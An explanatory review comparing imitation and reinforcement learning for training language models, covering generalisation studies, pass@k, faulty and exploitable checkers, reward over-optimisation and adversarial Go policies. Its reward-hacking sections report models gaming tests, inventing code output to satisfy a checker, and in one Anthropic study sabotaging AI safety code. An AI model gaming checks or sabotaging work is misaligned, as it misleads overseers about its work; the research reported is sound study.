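| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
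| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Training on the first demonstrations produced a model that followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was much worse at mathematics. Training with machine-checked rewards then recovered most of the lost mathematical performance and hardly changed instruction-following. The big rise in helpfulness came in the last stage, when the researchers added rewards from a model trained on preferences.

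DeepSeek-AI argues that human examples can limit a model's performance, because people often leave out the steps where they reflect on their work and check it. R1-Zero's lead on the olympiad and the science questions fits this argument. But R1's training also included a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations.

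Most of R1's demonstrations probably weren't human either. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers R1, describes the second set as about 800,000 examples, combining the best of the model's own answers with non-reasoning material. Supervised fine-tuning on answers that passed a check is imitation in form, but the check determines which answers the model imitates. This matters in the dispute over which method generalises better.

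### Does imitation only memorise?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) each teach a rule or only the training examples. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an arithmetic expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to follow directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left". In both tasks, the prompt stated which rule applied.

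Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used equal amounts of computation. The table shows the share of card games solved and the share of navigation steps taken correctly, both under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
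| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The fine-tuned model was presumably still answering with compass directions, because its score of 1.3% is far below what guessing among a few directions would give. Reinforcement learning produced modest gains, at least for the cards, and these depended on letting the model try again after the checker reported a mistake. Accuracy on the new card rule rose by 0.48 percentage points with one attempt per problem and by 5.99 with ten.

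Later work traces much of the failure to the training examples. Lin (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blames fixed prompts. If the rule never changes during training, a model can produce every example answer without using the sentence that states the rule. Lin found that varied prompts helped fine-tuned models follow new instructions, and that including chains of thought in the training examples helped them with harder problems, such as those with five cards instead of four. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on Lin's tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought, and that another well-known comparison stopped training early.

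Fixed prompts can't be the whole explanation, since Chu and colleagues' reinforcement learning also used a single rule and didn't collapse. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning only adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, whereas fine-tuning trains the model to match someone else's text. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* notes that many comparisons measure how well a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it learns something that transfers.

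The methods also differ in the amount of data they use, with thousands of demonstrations compared with millions of answers in a reinforcement learning run like R1-Zero's. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched the quantities on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Supervised fine-tuning generalised much better when it had as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced. When the total number of sampled answers was also the same, the two methods generalised equally well. With a careful mix of sources as well, fine-tuning generalised better than reinforcement learning.

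This is strong evidence against the idea that imitation itself leads to memorising. It is weaker evidence about imitating human choices, because people, unlike models, can't supply correct answers in such numbers. Someone also has to establish which answers are correct. When a checker does this, both methods learn from the checker, and they differ mainly in whether the model trains on its own current answers or on a stored collection.

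Researchers also disagree about whether demonstrations should come before reinforcement learning. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were necessary because the base model otherwise rambled and the checker could find no answer to reward. Too much fine-tuning was also harmful, since reinforcement learning couldn't correct a model that had already overfitted to one rule. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports studies in which prior fine-tuning helped weak base models and harmed strong ones. It also reports that several newer methods had appeared to beat the simple sequence of demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning, but some of those gains came from bugs in the training software. After researchers fixed the bugs, the simple sequence did best.

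### New abilities or greater reliability

Reinforcement learning raises the chance that a model's first answer is right. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers passes.

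The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

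Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, on six sets of mathematics problems. Throughout, the trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. Programming and visual problems gave similar results. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

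A model given many attempts may also guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on the AIME problems it rarely solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a guessed program seldom passes every test.

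The way GRPO computes updates could explain the narrowing. On a problem with a 0.1% success rate, almost no group contains a pass, so training almost never reinforces the rare correct approach. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems may make that approach even rarer. Loss of variety explains only part of the narrowing, however. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, the trained model still fell behind at large k.

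Their strongest claim, that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model, is less well supported. They showed that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they tested this with answers to only two problems. They also acknowledge that longer training, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction might give a different result.

ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia study, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer, more than 2,000 steps, on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed at every attempt. Gains were largest where the original was weak. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, the range of problems the model could solve stayed the same or narrowed after training. Both studies' findings can therefore be correct for the tasks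 and training lengths they examined.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the order of the training problems can also take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. A curriculum usually moves from easy problems to hard ones, which makes sense given the table of group sizes. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from 0.1% to 5%, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one pass rises from 0.8% to 34%.

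Reliability and ability are also harder to separate than they appear from pass@k. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it in 35% of attempts. Reinforcement learning that only made the individual steps more reliable would therefore look to users as if it had added an ability.

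### Copying a stronger model

A third option is distillation, in which a small model imitates the answers of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared two models built on the same 7-billion-parameter base, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. The distilled model scored well above the base at every number of attempts k, so it had learned to solve problems the base could not, as well as becoming more reliable. DeepSeek reported a similar comparison on a 32-billion-parameter base, where direct reinforcement learning reached 47.0% on the AIME and distillation reached 72.6%.

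These results favour imitation for passing on an existing ability. The teacher was much larger and had learned with the help of a checker, so the results don't show that a small model would have done as well from human demonstrations. A stronger teacher is also not always the best sole source of examples, since Hou and colleagues found that a mixed set clearly beat one generated entirely by a larger model. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, also finds that the choice of examples is important and proposes filtering them to help fine-tuned models generalise.

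### When checking is easier than producing

If imitation can match reinforcement learning given enough good examples, it is less obvious why reinforcement learning so often does better in practice. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines this question for human preferences, where the puzzle is clearest. Suppose people have compared pairs of summaries and chosen the one they prefer from each. Engineers can train the language model directly on these comparisons, or they can first train a reward model on them, then have the language model write new summaries and learn from the reward model's rankings. The second method adds no new human judgements, so it can't add information about what people prefer, yet it still tends to give better results.

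The paper first proves that, in an idealised case, the two routes end in the same place. The second half of the longer route looks for the policy with the highest reward plus a bonus for variety. With the two weighted equally, the solution gives each answer y to question x the probability

π(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ exp(r(x,y′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Now suppose the reward model has the form r(x,y) = log q(y|x) for some policy q. The exponential cancels the logarithm, the probabilities already add up to one, and the result is q itself. If the reward models under consideration correspond exactly to the available policies, finding the best reward model is the same task as finding the best policy.

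Experiments contradicted this equivalence. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting model, human comparisons and optimisation method for both routes. The longer route's win rate was higher by a roughly constant 10 to 12 points, however much of the data they used. Adding many more prompts barely helped, so extra practice didn't explain the advantage. The advantage remained when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, so it didn't depend on more varied training data for the reward model.

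Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is a simpler task than writing one. Similarly, checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the data may be enough to learn the judge but not the writer. Reinforcement learning then trains the writer, and it has to search only among policies that a simple judge would rate highly.

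If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and the longer route's advantage shrank to about one point at most. In the second, the model was scored on how much of a particular human summary it reproduced, and the advantage vanished. Judging that task requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. These results support the explanation but don't settle it, because two-word summaries may also leave less room for improvement of any kind.

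With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answers, so engineers don't have to train a model to judge them. If Swamy and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning should help most where answers are hard to find but a short program can check them. Their experiments all used models trained to judge summaries, so this extends their result by analogy, as they do themselves.

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion about demonstrations that are all correct. Most questions have many correct answers, and a demonstrator's choice among them may follow no simple pattern. If each of 100 questions has ten correct answers, and the demonstrator chooses at random from some subset of them, there are 1,023 possible subsets for each question and about 10³⁰¹ combinations overall. An imitator that tries to match the demonstrator's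 frequencies has to distinguish between these combinations, even though every answer in them is correct.

Joshi and colleagues therefore model what counts as correct instead of how the demonstrator behaves. They prove that ordinary likelihood training can fail in this setting even when the rule for correctness is simple. Their own learner needs a number of demonstrations proportional to

log(number of candidate rules) / ε

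to come within ε of a perfect demonstrator's accuracy, however many correct answers each question has. With a million candidate rules and ε = 0.05, this is about 280 demonstrations, times a constant. The method resembles an older one by Syed and Schapire, which gives more weight to the candidate rewards on which the learner trails the demonstrator. A useless rule that marks every answer correct does no harm, because the learner never trails under that rule.

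According to both papers, a learner can gain by working out the standard behind the examples before producing answers. Joshi and colleagues go further in one respect, since their learner needs only correct examples, without comparisons or failed answers. But their guarantee requires the true rule to be among the candidates, and they prove it for an abstract learner rather than a trained language model.

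Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network, the critic, to distinguish good reasoning from bad and used its scores as rewards. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with human-written solutions, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8% after this training and 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions. The method beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and test, but only when the best of three versions of the reward was chosen for each. With a version that scored every token, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 38.4% of the GSM8K problems.

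The critic learned to treat the model's own reasoning as good when its final answer matched the demonstration's. A checker for school mathematics makes the same comparison, although the researchers describe the method as free of any outside checker. The result therefore shows how much more a learner can extract from demonstrations that end in a definite answer, but it doesn't show how well the method would work for an essay.

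### Formal proof

Comparing only final answers can reward wrong reasoning that reaches the right number. Formal proofs avoid this problem because the model writes each step in a language such as Lean, and the proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows. Formal proofs also have the largest difference in effort between producing and checking, since finding a proof can take years and a computer can check it in moments.

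Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined Lean with the methods of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. A network proposes the next step of a proof, Lean returns what remains to be proved, and a search explores the most promising continuations. The system first learned from mathematical text and code, then from human-written Lean proofs, whereas AlphaZero started from random play. It then practised by reinforcement learning on tens of millions of formal statements, which a language model had translated from problems in ordinary language. A poor translation could still be useful for practice, because the system could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. For the hardest problems, it generated many variants and trained on those before retrying the original.

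At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and their combined score matched that of a silver medallist. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants have.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025), a language model, was trained in the same order. A general model broke hard theorems into smaller ones, a prover solved those, and the assembled proofs served as the first demonstrations. The model was then trained with GRPO and rewarded when Lean accepted its proof. Breaking up the theorems addresses the problem of groups in which no attempt passes, since a model that never proves the whole theorem may still prove some of its parts.

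Exact checking doesn't resolve the dispute about new abilities. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained provers with GRPO and found the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. The trained model needed fewer attempts to prove some theorems but did worse than sampling more proofs from the original model. Lean had checked every proof, so guessed answers could not have caused the narrowing. The researchers traced it to GRPO's tendency to reinforce proofs that were already likely and neglect rare ones. When they gave extra reward to correct proofs that the model was unlikely to produce, it solved more theorems across a wide range of attempt limits.

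## When the checker is wrong

Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof. Most other checkers make mistakes, and the harm to training depends mainly on which answers they get wrong.

### Errors that only slow learning

Suppose a checker passes right answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f, and a model is right with probability p. The model's expected reward is

p · t + (1 − p) · f = f + (t − f)p

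If the checker accepts right answers with probability t = 0.9 and wrong ones with probability f = 0.2, a model that is right half the time earns an average reward of 0.55, and one that is always right earns 0.90. Being right more often earns more whenever t is greater than f. If the two are equal, the reward contains no information about correctness, and if t is smaller, training makes the model worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation. The relation assumes that the checker's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is right, not on the question or the wording.

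Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how such errors affect the speed of learning under GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group. The average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by

(t − f) / √(q(1 − q)), where q = f + (t − f)p

and q is the share of answers that pass. In the earlier group of eight with two passes, this gap was 1.73 + 0.58, or 2.31. The table shows how errors change it.

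| Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Gap if 25% of answers are right | Gap if 75% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 90% | 20% | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| 100% | 50% | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 50% | 0% | 1.51 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 60% | −0.80 | −0.87 |

By this calculation, false passes slow learning more on hard questions, and false rejections slow it more on easy ones. Rad and colleagues' experiments with code fit the first prediction. For t − f = 0.3, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the scores as 14.6 when most errors were false passes, 16.0 when most were false rejections, and 20.8 with a clean checker.

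In Rad and colleagues' model, training eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect checker if the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones (t > f). Real training stops sooner, and some language models are more fragile than this result predicts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although t − f was still 0.4.

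Engineers who know t and f can correct for random errors. Cai and colleagues replace the reward r with (r − f)/(t − f). In the first example, a pass then counts as 1.14 and a fail as −0.29, so the reward averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. They apply the correction after GRPO compares answers within a group, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which would cancel a correction made earlier. With real checkers, Gupta and Joshi report that such corrections gain 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward.

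### Errors tied to particular answers

The calculation treats f as fixed, but f is an average over the wrong answers a model gives, and training changes which ones it gives. Suppose right answers pass 95% of the time, one wrong answer always passes, and all other wrong answers fail. If that one makes up a thousandth of the model's wrong answers, f is 0.001 and the checker looks excellent. But that wrong answer gets an average reward of 1.00 and a right answer gets 0.95, so the policy with the highest expected reward gives that wrong answer every time, which raises f to 1.

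Training produces so many answers that even a rare fault in the checker can come up many times. If one answer in 100,000 triggers a fault by chance, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers would have triggered it about 53 times.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They added different errors to a perfect checker and trained two models with each version. The table shows how often the trained models answered new sums correctly.

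| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
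| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models could avoid systematic rejections by changing how they wrote. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

The words "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because the models also learned the habits that came with each word. An answer that opens with "Certainly" usually continues with ordinary working, so accuracy rose for a while and then stalled once nearly every answer passed the check. To include "python", the models wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output.

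Egashira and colleagues then picked three-word phrases from the models' ordinary answers, one per training run, and had the checker accept any answer containing the phrase. Common phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers caused collapse, while common phrases from right answers usually made accuracy stall. Rare phrases from wrong answers mostly disappeared before they could do harm.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, it passed fewer wrong answers at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but the trained models did worse. Using the exact checker for one step in ten prevented most of the stalling. Preventing collapse required using it every second step, and even then the models kept triggering the fault while also producing correct work.

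### How often real checkers fail

Programs that compare a final answer with the known one mostly err by rejecting correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematical answers such programs pass are correct, but the programs pass only 86% to 93% of correct answers. For general science questions, they pass only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

Language models used as judges tend to err by passing wrong answers. On MATH-500, one judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. The difference between its pass rates for right and wrong answers was therefore about 0.50, compared with 0.90 for a program with fixed rules. Some false passes are easy to trigger. Judges have approved an answer consisting only of a colon, and in one training run against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

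Even proof checking can fail if the formal statement doesn't match the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of Lean problems that reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them proven mechanically. The faults included statements that were true for trivial reasons and others that nobody could prove.

Software tests have received the closest scrutiny. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests, which came with the project's own human-written fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

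Of the audited problems, 59.4% were faulty, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required unnecessary details, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. This selection finds tests that reject good fixes, because they make a problem look hard, but it largely misses tests that accept bad fixes. Rajan (2026), whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, used an automated attacker to search for such tests. The attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems sampled. It also succeeded on at least 25% of the problems in R2E-Gym, another collection of coding tasks.

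OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI-assisted reviewers judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while software engineers counted 249 (34.1%). The engineers found that weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

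The best models nevertheless passed 80.3%. By the engineers' count, a model that solved every sound task and every task with weak tests would pass about 75%, so the best models must also have passed some tasks with strict tests or misleading descriptions. Memorization may explain part of this. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one its reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the description omitted. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

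Weak tests don't always harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang (2026) in which weak tests for simple Python tasks raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new tasks almost unchanged. The number of false passes didn't grow over 800 steps. The model apparently found no general way to trigger false passes, so they were more like random errors.

### Over-optimisation

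When the checker is itself a trained network, its score can keep rising after the quality of the answers has started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people to provide the "true" score. They trained other reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against those, and tracked the true score.

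They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-n, involves no further training of the language model: it writes n answers, and a program keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the true score changed roughly as

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

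The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. If, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best of 10 answers has a true score of 0.83. The true score peaks at 1.00 for the best of 150 and falls to 0.66 for the best of 60,000, although the reward model rates that answer highest. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more judgements, generally allowed higher true scores.

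The true score in this experiment came from another network, so the curves may not describe human judgement exactly. Newer studies find the same pattern in tasks where a program can check the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained a small model using only rewards from a network that scores reasoning steps, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%.

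Models can also exploit checkers that are fixed programs. Helff and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles that ask for a general rule, with a checker that tested only whether the rule sorted the given examples correctly. The models learned to list the examples with their labels instead of finding a rule, and after about 250 steps the checker's score and the true score diverged. With a stricter check, the two scores did not diverge.

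A more accurate checker doesn't always improve the trained model much. Gupta and Joshi compare xVerify, a trained checker, with a rule-based program called Math-Verify. xVerify was far more accurate on a fixed collection of answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A fixed collection may contain few of the answers that a model learns to give during training.

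### Random rewards that raised scores

How much a model improves can be a misleading measure of its training signal, though researchers often use it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards and by 21.4 with rewards assigned at random. A random reward is as likely to follow a wrong answer as a right one, so it can't teach the model which answers are right. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

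Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12%, but a token at 90% can't reach the limit because no probability can exceed 100%. Without clipping, random rewards would raise and lower each token's probability equally on average. Clipping blocks some of the increases for rare tokens, so training reinforces what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing out code without running it, and its answers are more often correct when it does.

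Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the Qwen model had memorised MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model did this for any problem in a newer set. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, correct rewards produced steady improvement and random rewards did not. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the test's chat format, since the model scored much higher without that format before training.

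The cause is still disputed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network that activate memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds the clipping bias too small to explain the gains and reports gains in some models outside the Qwen family too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2 trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, but their results differed. Chance differences in which answers were rewarded can't explain that, so what a model has already learned must matter.

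An improvement after training therefore doesn't show that the checker's information caused it. A convincing test would include a random-reward comparison, several families of models and problems written after the models were trained. Many existing results lack these controls. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that train a model, and 44 of them use Qwen. Hou and colleagues also used Qwen models when they found that fine-tuning can match reinforcement learning, although any memorised answers would help both methods.

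### Blind spots in Go programs

A checker can also be very accurate in ordinary use and still have a large blind spot. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used to score professional moves. The opponent practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and eventually won more than 97% of its games against the program at superhuman settings, though human amateurs could easily beat the opponent itself.

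The opposing program won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it could no longer save it. When KataGo searched longer, the opponent won less often, but the weakness remained. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

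*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by several of the same researchers, tested three defences: a version of KataGo trained on examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three, often with variations on the same ring.

The blind spot probably has little effect on Shin and colleagues' results, because professionals weren't trying to create the positions that KataGo evaluates wrongly. But a system trained to beat KataGo or to maximise its evaluations would be rewarded for finding them. KataGo can therefore be reliable for measuring human play but unsafe as a training target.

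### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well with a checker without doing what it was meant to measure. In programming tasks, a model may interfere with the tests or write code that passes them without solving the problem. A model that can change its environment may also be able to change the check itself, so reward hacking can happen even without a neural network as the judge or a mistake in the grading.

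A model that learns to cheat a checker can also start to misbehave on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

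Ordinary safety training with human feedback made the model behave well in conversations, but problems remained in longer tasks. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though it still cheated almost every time. The researchers suggest that the model otherwise learns to associate cheating with being a bad actor in general. They deliberately supplied the information and chose vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

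Cheating also makes ability harder to measure. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't consider these figures robust, but the gap between them shows how much a score can depend on what the checker allows.

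### Is imitation safer?

A system trained to imitate people is not rewarded for finding a checker's faults. If people give a faulty answer once in 100,000 cases, an accurate imitator gives it just as rarely, even if a checker would always pass it. In the earlier chess example, the false score for move C misled only the checker-trained system. For the same reason, engineers sometimes penalise a system for departing from human behaviour.

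But people take shortcuts too. Programmers sometimes write code just to pass a test, and a model trained to imitate them will copy this as readily as good work. Imitation alone doesn't usually make a shortcut more common, but reinforcement learning afterwards can. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues (2026), which Gupta and Joshi summarise, six models first imitated worked solutions, of which only 1.2% contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without such examples also learned to cheat, but their performance only stalled.

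Imitation can also keep a model from finding a fault in the checker. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a model that had already learned to follow instructions, the model never used the word during training, so it didn't discover the fault, and it learned arithmetic normally.

Imitation loses this advantage if a checker chooses the examples. Suppose a model is right 25% of the time, and engineers keep only the answers that pass a checker that accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2). A model that imitates the kept answers is right 60% of the time, and a second round raises this to 87%. Random errors do little lasting harm, as in reinforcement learning. But a wrong answer that always passes becomes more common relative to the right answers by a factor of 1/0.9 each round. After enough rounds, the model almost always gives that wrong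 answer, even though it was trained only by imitation.

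## Bail, medicine and other decisions with recorded outcomes

Outside games and programming, the checker is usually a record of what happened after a decision, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, a patient survived or a defendant came back to court. Researchers have used such records for decades to compare experts with simple models, and the models often win. But the expert's decision often determines whether anyone learns the outcome, a problem that doesn't arise in chess.

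### Models of experts

Psychologists imitated experts with statistical models long before anyone trained a network on chess games. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted the ratings. This is behavioural cloning with a very small model, fitted without using the patients' true diagnoses.

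He then compared both sets of ratings with the diagnoses. For 86% of the psychologists, the model's ratings were more accurate than the psychologist's own. When he built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. But the gain was small. The average correlation with the diagnosis rose from 0.28 for the psychologists to 0.31 for the models, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

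An equation from earlier research shows where the gain comes from:

r(expert) = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

r(model) = G · Rₑ

Here Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the expert's ratings. G is the agreement between those two weighted sums. C measures any skill that a weighted sum can't express, such as recognising an informative combination of scores.

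An expert with Rₛ below 1 sometimes departs from their own rule, whether through insight or through boredom, fatigue or distraction. The averages for the 29 psychologists were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. Removing the departures therefore gained 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or 0.072, and lost 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or 0.046. The model did better because inconsistency reduced the psychologists' accuracy more than insight increased it.

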